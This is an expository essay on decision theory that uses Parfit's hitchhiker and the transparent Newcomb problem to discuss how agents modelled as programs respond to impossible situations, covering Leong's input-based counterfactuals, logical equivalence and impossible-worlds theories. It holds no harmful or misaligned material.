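# Impossible situations and impossible inputs in decision theory

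## The problem: a perfect predictor and an agent who never pays

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The field relies heavily on thought experiments, short invented stories in which plausible rules of choice lead to different choices. Many of these stories include a predictor, who works out in advance what the agent will do and arranges the agent's circumstances accordingly. When the predictor is never wrong, some of the stories contradict themselves. The agent is in a situation where the predictor would never have put an agent of that kind, and the theorist wants to know what the agent does there.

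Such a question may not have an answer, or even a meaning. One proposal is to ask instead how the agent's program responds to an input that represents the impossible situation. The dispute over this proposal is partly about decision theory and partly about philosophical logic, and most of it concerns two stories.

### The hitchhiker and the two boxes

A hitchhiker is running out of water in a desert, and a driver stops beside him. She will take him to town if and only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. Once he is safe in town, nothing can make him pay. The driver is a perfect predictor, one that is never wrong about what the agent does. Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the outcomes in utility, a measure of how much an agent values a result. The hitchhiker loses 1,000,000 units if he stays in the desert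 and 50 if he pays, and nothing else changes his utility.

Leong writes the story as a list of facts about five variables: the time, the hitchhiker's location, the driver's prediction, the hitchhiker's act and his utility. The hitchhiker meets the driver in the desert at time 0. At time 1 he is in town if the prediction was "Pay", and still in the desert if it was "Don't Pay". On the intended reading, an agent who always pays ends with a utility of −50, and one who never pays ends with −1,000,000. Leong says the consensus on LessWrong is that one ought to pay, and that the case is surprisingly hard to define formally.

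The other story is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"), and a predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. In the transparent version, the agent can also see into box B before choosing, so the rule for filling it must specify what the agent sees. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box when faced with a visibly full box B.

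Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are nearly the same. In both, the driver or predictor confers a large benefit if and only if she predicts that the agent will make a small sacrifice after receiving it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call one-boxing here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and they find it odd that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that people answer differently because the hitchhiker story makes death in the desert vivid, while the Newcomb story draws attention to the money a one-boxer gives up.

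Neither Parfit's hitchhiker nor Newcomb's problem originally had a perfect predictor. In Derek Parfit's story, written in the 1980s, a traveller breaks down in a desert at midnight and promises a passing stranger a reward on reaching home. He knows that he never does what is worse for himself, and a blush or his tone of voice gives him away when he lies, so the stranger leaves him there. Parfit used the case to argue that a purely self-interested disposition can be bad for the person who has it. Later versions made the driver better at detecting lies. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* she is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who reads faces for a living, and Yudkowsky and Soares give her 99% accuracy. The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick's chooser has only "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and both boxes are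 opaque, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version to Gary Drescher's work of 2006. Theorists are still clarifying the original problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) lists conditions that are seldom stated, including that the participant has ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes.

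### Agents as programs

The participants in Newcomb's problem are usually human. Much of the literature on perfect predictors idealises the participants as deterministic programs and introduces some vocabulary for doing so.

A deterministic program returns the same action whenever it receives the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a calculator: a working calculator always gives the same sum for 6288 + 1048, and a decision function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so by logical necessity. The input is the string of observations and memories that the program receives. For a hitchhiker in town, it would be roughly "I was in the desert, a driver picked me up, now I am in town". Drescher, in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, argues that such a program can still choose, because choosing is itself a kind of computation. In his example, a simulated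 creature calculates that one step would bring it fruit and the other would take it over a cliff, and it moves towards the fruit because of that calculation. On this view, the creature makes a choice even though the outcome was settled beforehand, just as a program that adds up a list of numbers still does the addition.

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every input, including inputs the agent never receives. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) follows the usual convention of considering only deterministic policies. A deterministic policy can still describe an agent who tosses a coin, if the result of the toss counts as part of the agent's input.

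In the transparent Newcomb problem only two inputs matter, a full box B and an empty one, so there are four policies.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | State of box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take B alone | full | $1,000,000 |
| take B alone | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take B alone | empty | $0 |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

The filling rule needs its extra clause because of the agent who takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty. Suppose the predictor had to fill B if and only if the agent ends up one-boxing, whatever the agent sees. If she fills it, this agent takes both boxes, so she should have left it empty. If she leaves it empty, the agent takes only B, so she should have filled it. Arbital concludes that no predictor could follow such a rule for every possible agent. With the clause, she leaves B empty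 and makes no mistake, because she predicted only what the agent would do if B were full.

Finally, two sets of claims are logically equivalent when each follows from the other. For example, "he is in town and has not paid" is equivalent to "it is false that he either has paid or is not in town". A situation here is a state of affairs described by a set of claims, and logically equivalent sets describe the same situation.

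### Deriving the contradiction

Take a hitchhiker whose policy is never to pay, and suppose that he is in town after all.

1. The driver takes the hitchhiker to town only if she predicts that he will pay there. (The story's rule.)
2. Her predictions about what he does in town are never wrong. (She is a perfect predictor.)
3. The hitchhiker never pays. (A fact about this agent.)
4. The hitchhiker is in town, and the driver took him there. (The scenario.)
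5. The driver predicted that he would pay. (From 1 and 4.)
6. He pays. (From 2, 4 and 5.)
7. He does not pay. (From 3.)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The same contradiction arises with the boxes if the filling of box B replaces the ride, and an agent who takes both boxes on seeing B full replaces the never-payer. In a later post, *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong lists three assumptions that cannot all hold: a two-boxer sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects one-boxing in that situation, and the predictor is perfect. The contradiction requires all three. For example, a driver who errs even once in ten thousand cases could bring a never-payer to town.

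A situation is impossible for an agent when its description, together with the facts about the agent, implies a contradiction. Leong calls scenarios that are possible for some agents but not for others "conditionally consistent". For example, being in town is possible for a hitchhiker who always pays but impossible for one who never pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow either of the two standard decision theories never pay. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects, and once the hitchhiker is in town, paying has no good effects for him. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how good the news of it would be, and in town the news that he is $1,000 poorer (the fee in their version) is bad. If a perfect driver's treatment of never-payers has no clear meaning, it is unclear what the story implies about agents who follow either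 theory.

### Everything follows

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. This is called the principle of explosion. Here, he pays (line 6), so it is true that he pays or his utility is one billion, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. But he does not pay (line 7), so the other half must be true, and his utility is one billion. The same steps would prove any other statement.

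Lines 6 and 7 already imply both that a never-payer in town would pay and that he would not. By explosion, every other statement follows too, so no conclusion drawn from the scenario is informative. Someone calculating the hitchhiker's utility in town can prove that it is 0 because he kept his money, that it is −50 because he paid, and that it is one billion. Nobody can use these results to judge whether never paying is a good policy.

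Explosion also makes all impossible situations logically equivalent, because every contradictory set of claims implies every other. The never-payer being in town and the two-boxer facing a full box are then the same situation, although one story contains a desert and the other contains boxes. Leong remarks that all contradictory situations seem to be the same.

### What the driver has to predict

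A logician might see no problem here, since stories often exclude cases. Lines 1 to 3 are consistent without line 4, and they imply that line 4 is false, meaning that the agent who never pays does not get to town.

This reply fails because the driver cannot reach her decision without considering the excluded case. To apply her rule, she needs a prediction of what this man would do in town. For a never-payer, that means supposing he is in town while keeping everything else in the story, including her own infallibility, which brings back all of lines 1 to 4. The fault therefore lies in the problem statement. The −1,000,000 that a never-payer is meant to receive depends on the prediction "Don't Pay", and nothing so far defines when the driver makes that prediction about him. The *Perfect Predictor* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes the same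 difficulty, saying it is unclear what exactly the driver is predicting for someone who always defects. Leong's list of variables has the same gap. The prediction variable stands for the hitchhiker's action "if the driver were to drop them in town", but Leong immediately warns that this is problematic to define and postpones the formal definition of a perfect predictor.

A tempting repair is to treat the prediction as a plain if-then statement of classical logic, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. The driver would then take the hitchhiker if and only if the statement "if he is in town, he pays" is true. Leave a never-payer in the desert and the "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true, and by her own rule she should have taken him. Take him to town and he does not pay, so the statement is false, and she should have left him. In symbols, with T for "he is in town" and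 P for "he pays", the rule is

$$T \leftrightarrow (T \rightarrow P),$$

and this is logically equivalent to $T \wedge P$. The supposed rule for deciding whom to rescue amounts to the bare claim that this hitchhiker is in town and pays. A never-payer has no place in such a story, not even in the desert.

So the driver needs a stronger "would", the one used in counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would be true if something perhaps false were true. Drescher relies on such a conditional when he recommends one-boxing in front of a visibly full box. He argues that if you took both boxes, contrary to what must be the case for you to be there, the box would have been empty. He acknowledges that a fully convincing case would need a theory of this "would", which he has not presented.

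The problem also affects the agent's own deliberation. For a hitchhiker who is already in town with a perfect driver, paying is the only act consistent with the story, and no agent can reach the outcome "in town with his money", worth 0. Leong makes the parallel point about the full box, where one-boxing is the only consistent choice and the decision problem becomes trivial if read literally. A commenter on that post saw no mystery, because the predictor can simulate the two-boxer, show it a simulated full box, and see what it does. He wrote a small program to demonstrate this. Leong accepted this as a reinterpretation of the problem but objected to glossing over the change, since in the usual wording the agent itself, not a simulation of it, looks at the full box.

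## Asking about inputs instead of situations

Replacing the agent with a simulation does not by itself remove the contradiction because, as Leong remarks in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, nobody has defined what it means to simulate an impossible situation. He worked out his own solution for the hitchhiker in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* in August 2018. A hitchhiker who never pays cannot be in town if the driver predicts perfectly, but the hitchhiker's program can still receive the observations that a paying hitchhiker has on reaching town, and it will respond to them somehow. Leong proposes that the driver predicts this response.

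### The construction

Leong first separates the agent from the rest of the world. A "world model with holes" is a collection of facts about the world that omits every fact about how one agent, here the hitchhiker, decides. It does include the rules of the story, such as the driver's policy on whom to take. W is the set of all such models, and O is a set of sequences of observations, with at least one sequence for each model. For the hitchhiker, W and O have three members each.

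| Number | World model | Act | Prediction | Utility | Observation sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1: time 0, desert | not in town | open | 0 | o1: the rules; desert at time 0 |
| 2 | w2: time 1, town | open | Pay | open | o2: the rules; desert at time 0; town at time 1 |
| 3 | w3: time 1, desert | not in town | Don't Pay | −1,000,000 | o3: the rules; desert at time 0; desert at time 1 |

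The open entries depend on how the hitchhiker decides, so they stay blank until somebody specifies that. Each model is consistent while those entries are blank. This is true even of w2, which puts him in town with a driver who predicts perfectly, because w2 doesn't specify whether he is the kind of man who pays. It becomes contradictory only if we fill in the blanks with a hitchhiker who never pays.

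The fact-derivation algorithm f takes a sequence of observations and returns a number that stands for a world model, with f(o1) = 1, f(o2) = 2 and f(o3) = 3. The map m converts each number back to its model, so m(2) = w2. D is the set of decision algorithms the hitchhiker might have. Each algorithm d in D takes the number from f and returns an act, so the hitchhiker's response to a sequence o is d(f(o)).

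Leong's decision algorithms take numbers as their arguments, rather than world models, which would seem more natural, because some observation sequences lead to no coherent model for some agents. If the never-payer is given w2 with the hole filled by a description of himself, he has a contradictory set of claims to reason from. By the principle of explosion, any conclusion follows from such a set, so it would not favour any one response. The number 2 avoids this problem because it is not a claim and so has no logical consequences. A decision algorithm that acts on numbers is in effect a table with three rows, and a never-payer's table has an entry in row 2 even though he can never be in the corresponding world.

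The algorithms could also have acted directly on observations. Passing them through f first has the advantage that f is the same for every hitchhiker, whatever his decision algorithm, so payers and never-payers classify the sequence that ends in town in the same way. A real never-payer who knew himself well might classify it differently. He could reason that a perfect driver would never have brought a man like him to town, conclude that he was dreaming, and respond to the dream. In Leong's construction, such reasoning can affect what the decision algorithm does with the number, but not the number itself.

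### Two hitchhikers

Leong names two decision algorithms, Always Pay and Never Pay. They respond differently to the input 2, the only one for which there is anyone to pay.

The first case is a hitchhiker who runs Always Pay. The driver wants to know what he would do in town, so she starts from o2, the observation sequence that ends there. The fact-derivation algorithm turns o2 into 2, and Always Pay returns "Pay", so she predicts "Pay" and takes him. At time 1 he is in town and his observations are o2, so his algorithm receives 2 and he pays, as she predicted. His utility is −50.

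For Never Pay she uses the same sequence and gets the same number, but this algorithm returns "Don't Pay". She predicts "Don't Pay" and drives off. At time 1 the hitchhiker is still in the desert, his observations are o3, and his utility is −1,000,000. He never receives o2. Her prediction is still correct because it is about his algorithm's output for input 2, which is defined whether or not he ever receives the corresponding observations.

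These are the outcomes the story was meant to have. Each open entry in w2 has only one possible value, because everyone the driver brings to town pays and ends with −50.

With T for "he is in town", the driver's rule is now

$$T \leftrightarrow \big(d(2) = \text{Pay}\big).$$

The earlier attempt to state the driver's rule with a plain if-then had T on both sides, so it could not consistently describe a never-payer, even in the desert. Here the right-hand side is a fact about the hitchhiker's algorithm, which is true or false wherever he is. For a never-payer both sides are false, and the story is consistent. Adding that he is in town brings back the contradiction, but the driver can now decide without supposing that he is there.

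Leong thinks that any argument for paying needs this step, even one meant to avoid it. In the comments on another of his posts, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, a reader suggested that an agent could look for a proof that it wins given that it makes a certain decision. The agent would then not have to work out the consequences of decisions it does not make. Leong replied that the proof would still require a definition of what the driver predicts. Without one, nobody can say that an agent who never pays fails to reach town, and an agent who reached town without paying would have won.

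### The general definition

Let o be a sequence of observations, let d₀ be a decision algorithm that is consistent with o, and let d₁ be one that is not. Let w = m(f(o)), the world model to which the sequence leads. Leong then defines what d₁ would do in w as

$$d_1(f(o)).$$

What an incompatible agent would do in a situation is its response to the input from which a compatible agent would infer that situation. A perfect predictor always predicts this response.

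The definition depends on the algorithm d₀, although d₀ does not appear in the formula. The sequence o2 represents being in town because some hitchhikers, the ones who pay, receive o2 exactly when they are in town. Leong made this point in reply to a reader of his next post, *A Short Note on UDT*. The reader objected that treating observations as a mere index for looking up a decision throws away the understanding of the world that they provide. Leong answered that he uses observations as an index only for agents who are incompatible with the situation. Any compatible agent who has the same observations concludes that it is in that situation, so the index is hardly arbitrary.

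UDT in that title stands for updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance. Leong had come to believe that UDT already relied on his idea. The post also extends the term "conditionally consistent" from situations to the inputs that represent them, meaning that some agents can receive such an input and others cannot. An agent is compatible with a situation if it can be in that situation without contradiction, or with an input if it can receive that input without contradiction. Otherwise, the two are incompatible.

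In the hitchhiker problem, being in the desert at time 0 is compatible with every hitchhiker, so it is not conditionally consistent. Being in town at time 1 is compatible with Always Pay and incompatible with Never Pay. The reverse is true of being in the desert at time 1, because a driver who predicts perfectly would not have left a paying hitchhiker there. Whether a hitchhiker is compatible with the desert at time 1 depends on their response to input 2, which nobody in the desert receives.

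To be useful, a definition of this kind should preserve the answers to questions that already had one, and this definition does. Suppose an agent with decision algorithm d is compatible with w. Then there is a consistent history in which the agent is in w and observes o. Given o, the fact-derivation algorithm f returns the number of w, and the agent does whatever d returns for that number, which is d(f(o)). Asking what the agent does in w therefore gives the same act as asking about the input. The definition adds something only where the ordinary question had no informative answer.

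The agent always has some response to the input, though Leong allows that it might do nothing or crash. The driver can treat either response as a failure to pay, because a passenger who arrives in town and does nothing has not paid.

### Why some agents are excluded

On this account, the agent's response explains why the agent never reaches the situation. The never-payer is not in town because his algorithm returns "Don't Pay" for input 2. Before the construction, Leong had wondered how a promise not to pay in an impossible situation could be a commitment to anything. Under the construction, it is a commitment to act in a certain way given a certain series of observations.

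The same account resolves a case raised in the comments on the *Short Note*. Leong described an agent who refuses to pay in every coherent situation. This description does not directly cover what the agent does when told that he is in town, because he can work out that the situation is incoherent for him. His algorithm must still return "Don't Pay" for this input, 2. If it returned "Pay", the driver would take him to town, the situation would be coherent for him, and he would pay in it, contrary to the description. He therefore stays in the desert with the ordinary never-payers.

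Leong points out that this explanation has a limit, because some situations might exclude agents on grounds other than their responses. For example, a driver might take only passengers whose program has an even number of lines. Two programs could respond identically to every input, yet only one of them might have an even number of lines and get to town. The definition still assigns the excluded program an act in town, but that act is not why the driver excludes it, so a better act would not get it a lift. Leong says that updateless decision theory is not designed for problems like this.

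The transparent Newcomb problem is within the limit, because the predictor there cares only about what the agent does. Leong returned to it in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) to compare what one-boxers and two-boxers receive. What a two-boxer receives depends on what the predictor expects him to do when he sees that box B is full, a situation he can never be in. Leong defines that expectation as the response the predictor gets when she simulates the agent on an input representing this inconsistent situation. Given an input that represents box B as full, the two-boxer's program takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves B empty.

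In the same post, Leong objects to the common assumption that the predictor must contain a working copy of the agent to find this out, since she might reach the answer by high-level reasoning about him. Leong's definition allows either full simulation or reasoning, because it specifies only which fact about the program she must get right, not how she discovers it.

### Several inputs for one situation

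Leong admits one potential problem, that several sequences of observations may lead to the same world model. Suppose the hitchhiker might reach town by day or after dark, and the rules of the story don't depend on which. Both sequences then lead to w2, and f returns 2 for both. A decision algorithm receives only this number, so every algorithm in D must respond to both sequences in the same way. No algorithm in D can represent a hitchhiker who would pay in daylight but leave without paying after dark.

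Leong proposes describing the world more precisely, so that arriving by day and arriving after dark become separate models with separate numbers. He adds that such details may affect predictions about impossible situations even when they seem irrelevant to the decision problem. For example, if the driver consults the daylight-only payer's response to the daylight sequence and they arrive after dark, he leaves without paying and her prediction is wrong. To predict perfectly, she has to consult the sequence for the actual hour of arrival. The journey determines that hour for passengers she takes, but for a man she leaves behind, it has to be assumed because the journey never happened. Under a different assumption, she might have rescued the same man.

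This means that more than one input sometimes represents the situation. Where agents respond differently to those inputs, whoever tells the story has to choose among them. The contradiction does not come back, though, because the hour of arrival is an ordinary fact about roads and distances.

### The rules as an observation

Each of Leong's observation sequences begins with the rules of the story, which he acknowledges is slightly unusual. People do not normally observe that a driver is a perfect predictor. He suggests imagining an oracle that lets the hitchhiker learn such facts directly.

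Without the rules, the sequence "desert, then town" would also fit a lift from a driver who takes anybody, or from one who is nearly always right. A hitchhiker might well treat the first driver differently, and Leong thinks an agent may reasonably act differently towards the second than towards a perfect one. The input therefore has to include the rules for the response to be a response to this story. Including them also lets the method cover abstract problems. One can always ask how a real agent facing a real problem responds to the input it receives. In a thought experiment, the participants often just know the set-up, and Leong makes that knowledge part of the input.

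The oracle is hard to reconcile with another of Leong's remarks. When Never Pay receives the number for the town, he says, the situation is impossible according to the agent's model, but the model could be wrong, so the observations might really occur. This is plausible if the hitchhiker has only heard that the driver is perfect. Her reputation may be undeserved, in which case a never-payer could find himself in town with these observations, but this could not happen if an infallible oracle supplied the rules. The definition works in both cases because it requires only an entry in the never-payer's table. The idea that he has committed himself to something he might one day have to do makes sense only if the rules he observes can be false.

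The sequence o2 is also slightly circular, because it includes the rules and one of the rules is about o2. That rule is that the driver is perfect, which under Leong's definition means that her prediction equals the hitchhiker's response to o2. This is harmless if the rule refers to the sequence by a description, such as "the observations that end in town". It would be a problem only if the rule had to quote the sequence in full, because the quotation would then have to contain itself.

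### The thousandth digit of pi

Leong considers extending the method to the question "What if the 1000th digit of Pi were even?" The thousandth digit after the decimal point is a 9, so the supposition contradicts arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein call such a logically impossible counterfactual a counterpossible in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Leong notes that one can avoid the contradiction by giving a program the input "the thousandth digit of pi is even" and recording what it does, but he concedes that this offers few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

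The definition relies on two things that are missing here. The first is a compatible agent. Some hitchhikers can be in town, which establishes that o2 represents being in town. But the digit is odd for everybody, so no agent could receive the input and correctly infer that the digit is even. The supposition that the digit is even is therefore impossible and not conditionally consistent. If the input represents that supposition, it must do so for some other reason, such as the ordinary meaning of the words.

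The second is a question about an act. The driver wanted to know what the hitchhiker would do, and a program's response to an input is the right kind of answer. But someone who asks what would follow if the digit were even usually wants to know what else would be different, such as whether the neighbouring digits would change or which calculations would give different results. A program's response shows what the program does when told that the digit is even, but gives no information about the other digits.

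## Logical equivalence and sameness of representation

Asking about inputs instead of situations helps only if two inputs can differ even when they describe the same situation. This depends on when two descriptions count as the same. Leong explained in the comments on *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that he treats situations as the same when they are logically equivalent, but representations as the same only when they have the same formulation. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor who writes on decision theory, questioned the argument Leong based on this distinction.

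### How all impossible situations become one

Leong's argument has four premises.

1. A situation is a set of claims, and the set includes the agent's program.
2. Logically equivalent sets of claims describe the same situation.
3. All contradictory sets are logically equivalent, by the principle of explosion.
4. An agent that acts on situations has exactly one response to each situation.

Such an agent therefore has a single response to everything that is impossible for it, "even across multiple problems", as Leong wrote. For example, being in town and facing a full box B are both impossible for an agent that never pays and always takes both boxes, so they are the same situation for it, although they are different inputs. A program that acts on inputs can return "Don't Pay" for the first and "take both" for the second. A program that acts on situations has to return the same output for both,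 even though "Don't Pay" is not an option when choosing boxes.

A more general response, such as "refuse the sacrifice", makes sense in both stories, but giving it to the agent is not enough. Suppose a second driver, who also predicts perfectly, works the same road. She dislikes money and takes a hitchhiker to town if and only if she predicts that he will not pay her. A contrary hitchhiker would refuse to pay the first driver and insist on paying the second, so both leave him in the desert.

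An agent that acts on situations cannot be refused by both drivers, as this man is. Let r be the agent's one response to every contradiction, and let each driver predict whatever the agent returns for the situation of being in town with her. Suppose r is "Pay". If being in town with the first driver is consistent for the agent, he pays there. If it is contradictory, he returns r, which is also "Pay", so she takes him in both cases. If r is "Don't Pay", the second driver takes him by the same reasoning. An agent that acts on inputs has a separate entry for each driver, and the contrary hitchhiker's entries make both drivers refuse him.

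### Nesov's replies

Nesov accepted that the situations count as the same if a theorist puts the agent's program in the same set as claims that contradict it. But he thought it just as natural to remove the program and try alternatives in its place, as Leong himself does with his world models with holes. This amounts to rejecting premise 1. Without the program, "in town with a perfect driver" and "facing a full box B with a perfect predictor" are both consistent. Neither implies the other, so they are different situations even by the standard of logical equivalence.

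His next reply concerns premise 4. An agent that acts on situations has to treat equivalent theories the same way, and Nesov pointed out that it is in general impossible to decide whether two theories are equivalent. This is not a problem for the hitchhiker story, which is short enough to check with a truth table, but it is for an agent that must also handle descriptions of numbers and programs.

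Suppose every description includes the axioms of basic arithmetic, and the agent's program always finishes. Then the program can fully respect equivalence only by giving the same response to every description. Otherwise, it would return some response r for all contradictions and something else for some description D. For any sentence of arithmetic s, the description "D, and s" is equivalent to D if the axioms prove s, and contradictory if they refute s. The program would therefore return r whenever s is refutable and never when s is provable, so its responses would separate every provable sentence from every refutable one. A standard theorem of logic shows that no program can do this.

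Leong can accept this result. It means that the agent in his argument is an idealisation, and that any real program with more than one response acts on representations.

Nesov also noted that the collapse requires an agent that doesn't know where its theories came from, so that "this essential data is somehow lost". Research on belief revision, which studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs, describes this loss precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* distinguishes a belief base, which lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently, from a belief set, which adds everything that follows from them. There are many inconsistent belief bases but only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence of the language.

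A reasoner with an inconsistent base can repair it by giving up some of its less important members. If the base describes a never-payer in town, dropping "he is in town" leaves a never-payer in the desert, while dropping "he never pays" leaves a man in town who pays. The two-boxer's base has different repairs, which involve boxes. A reasoner who has kept only the belief set cannot make these repairs, because the set contains every sentence and its negation, and nothing marks which sentences were the original claims.

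Consistent bases can also differ in this way. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that she will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets are the same. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

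Premise 3 depends on classical logic. Another commenter on Leong's post observed that explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything, does not hold in paraconsistent logics. Leong answered, in his exchange with Nesov, that only some agents can reason about paraconsistent situations, whereas every real agent does something when it receives an input.

### Contents as sets of possible worlds

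The same collapse occurs when theorists replace sentences with possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. On this approach, the content of a claim is the set of worlds where it is true. No world makes a contradiction true, so the content of every contradiction is the empty set. Writing [A] for the set of worlds where A is true,

$$[\text{never-payer in town}] = \varnothing = [\text{two-boxer facing a full box}].$$

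There is only one empty set, so the two stories have the same content. Here the information about their origin is missing from the start, because a set of worlds does not include the sentences used to pick it out.

Consistent claims are also treated as the same if they are true in the same worlds. Philosophers call a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between such claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021). A later edition of the entry gives the example of a job applicant. A 40% chance of succeeding is the same as a 60% chance of failing, yet people who hear the first wording are more likely to believe the outcome will be good, and so to apply. Belief therefore seems to be hyperintensional. An agent's response to an input is also hyperintensional if its program can distinguish the two wordings. One way to model such distinctions is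 to add impossible worlds to the possible ones.

### Finer standards of sameness

Between identical wording and logical equivalence there are intermediate standards. The table runs from the strictest to the loosest.

| Standard | Two descriptions are the same if | Example of a pair that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical string | they match character by character | "He is in town" and "He is in town" |
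| Renaming | they differ only in arbitrary labels | "some driver x took him" and "some driver y took him" |
| Equality provable within a bound | a proof of at most n lines derives each from the other | "he is in town and has not paid" and "it is false that he either has paid or is not in town" |
| Logical equivalence | each follows from the other, however long the proof | a set of axioms, and the same axioms with a theorem that takes a million lines to prove |

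Unless the bound n is very small, a pair that passes one standard also passes the looser ones. Renaming covers only labels with no meaning of their own, like x and y. It doesn't cover replacing "town" with "full box" and "pay" with "leave box A" in the hitchhiker story. That would produce something very close to the transparent Newcomb problem, but it would change what the sentences say, and the new story would not be logically equivalent to the original.

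A limit on proof length, which seems a natural compromise for an agent with limited time, does not sort descriptions into groups. Suppose the limit is 100 lines, and proofs within it show that A is equivalent to B and that B is equivalent to C. The shortest proof that A is equivalent to C may take 200 lines, in which case A and C fail the test. If we count A and C as the same because a chain of short proofs connects them, longer chains bring back full logical equivalence.

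The bound also does little to distinguish impossible stories from one another. The contradiction about the never-payer in town took seven lines to derive. By explosion, each further claim takes two more lines, so a four-claim story about boxes follows in about fifteen lines. A reasoner who accepts explosion and can follow thirty lines would already count the two stories as the same.

If two descriptions count as the same only when their wording is identical or differs by renaming, the stories stay separate, but so do harmless paraphrases. In simple cases, Leong's fact-derivation algorithm separates the stories while keeping paraphrases together, because it sorts inputs by the world model that a compatible agent would infer. For example, two paraphrases of "you are in town" can both lead to the number 2, while "box B is full" leads to another number.

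Theorists sometimes need to distinguish identical propositions from logically equivalent ones within a single model. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025), a paper on agents who are aware of different things, describes a model in which each agent has its own language. One relation connects identical propositions from different languages, and another connects logically equivalent ones.

### Lipman's impossible worlds

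*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) develops a theory for agents who miss some logical equivalences. An agent is logically omniscient if he knows everything that follows from what he knows. In the paper's opening example, someone can take either $100 or a box containing f(1) dollars. The definition of f is written on a blackboard: f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Suppose f(1) is in fact 200.

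In the usual model of choice, every state of the world is logically consistent. The box therefore pays $200 in every state, so in the model it is the same option as $200 in cash. A person who doesn't know the digit and cautiously takes the $100 appears to prefer less money to more.

Lipman starts from pieces of information, which can be sentences or formulas, and a rule that specifies which sets of them are consistent. The largest consistent sets are the true states of the world. An act assigns an amount of money to each true state. For every consistent set of information I, the agent has a preference ordering ≽_I over acts, which reflects the reasoning he has done about I. Let S(I) be the set of true states where everything in I holds. Two sets I and I′ are logically equivalent when S(I) = S(I′).

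His first result is that an agent who maximises expected utility over the true states must respect every logical equivalence:

$$S(I) = S(I') \;\Rightarrow\; \succsim_I \;=\; \succsim_{I'}.$$

The proof is that such an agent responds to I by ruling out the states outside S(I), and equivalent information rules out the same states. Lipman traces the difficulty to treating information as a set of states, not to using probabilities or Bayesian updating.

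He then adds impossible worlds to match the agent's mistakes. The agent recognises an equivalence, written I ≈ I′, if the two sets are equivalent and he has the same preferences given either. Where he fails to recognise one, the theorist adds a world in which one set is true and the other is not. The enlarged collection S* has to satisfy

$$I \approx I' \iff S^*(I) = S^*(I').$$

This is not possible for every agent. Say that I is at least as informative as I′ if the agent recognises I as equivalent to I′, or to I and I′ together. Lipman proves that a suitable S* exists if and only if this relation meets two conditions. It must be transitive, and I must be at least as informative as a set exactly when it is at least as informative as each piece of information in that set. If a utility function can also represent the agent's preferences given each I, either of two further assumptions is enough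 to represent him as maximising expected utility over S*. One is just that the possible pieces of information include a contradiction. In the √2 example, the person's choice of $100 reveals an impossible world in which the box is empty.

Lipman acknowledges that transitivity is a restriction. An agent with limited time might be able to deduce I′ from I, or I″ from I′, but not I″ from I. The theory excludes such an agent because his deductions are not transitive, which is also why a bound on proofs fails to sort descriptions into groups.

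The theory also does not apply directly to impossible inputs, because Lipman considers only preferences given consistent information. He doubts that anyone would have sensible preferences after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. If the never-payer's information includes his own program, it is likewise inconsistent once he is in town, and the theory assigns him no preference there. It does assign him one if the program is left out. Impossible worlds in Lipman's theory represent an agent's errors about consistent descriptions. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin 2020) develops a related method for identifying from behaviour which implications an agent has missed.

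### Choosing between programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start without any states of the world. Their agent chooses between short programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google". Each program is built from primitive choices, such as buying a share, and tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world that can be combined using "and" and "not". The agent also has a theory, AX, the set of tests he takes to be obviously true.

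Their main example is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. The other group read that 10 die in the post-operative period and 66 are dead by the end of five years. Each group read the figures for radiation in the same form as those for surgery. Of the people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

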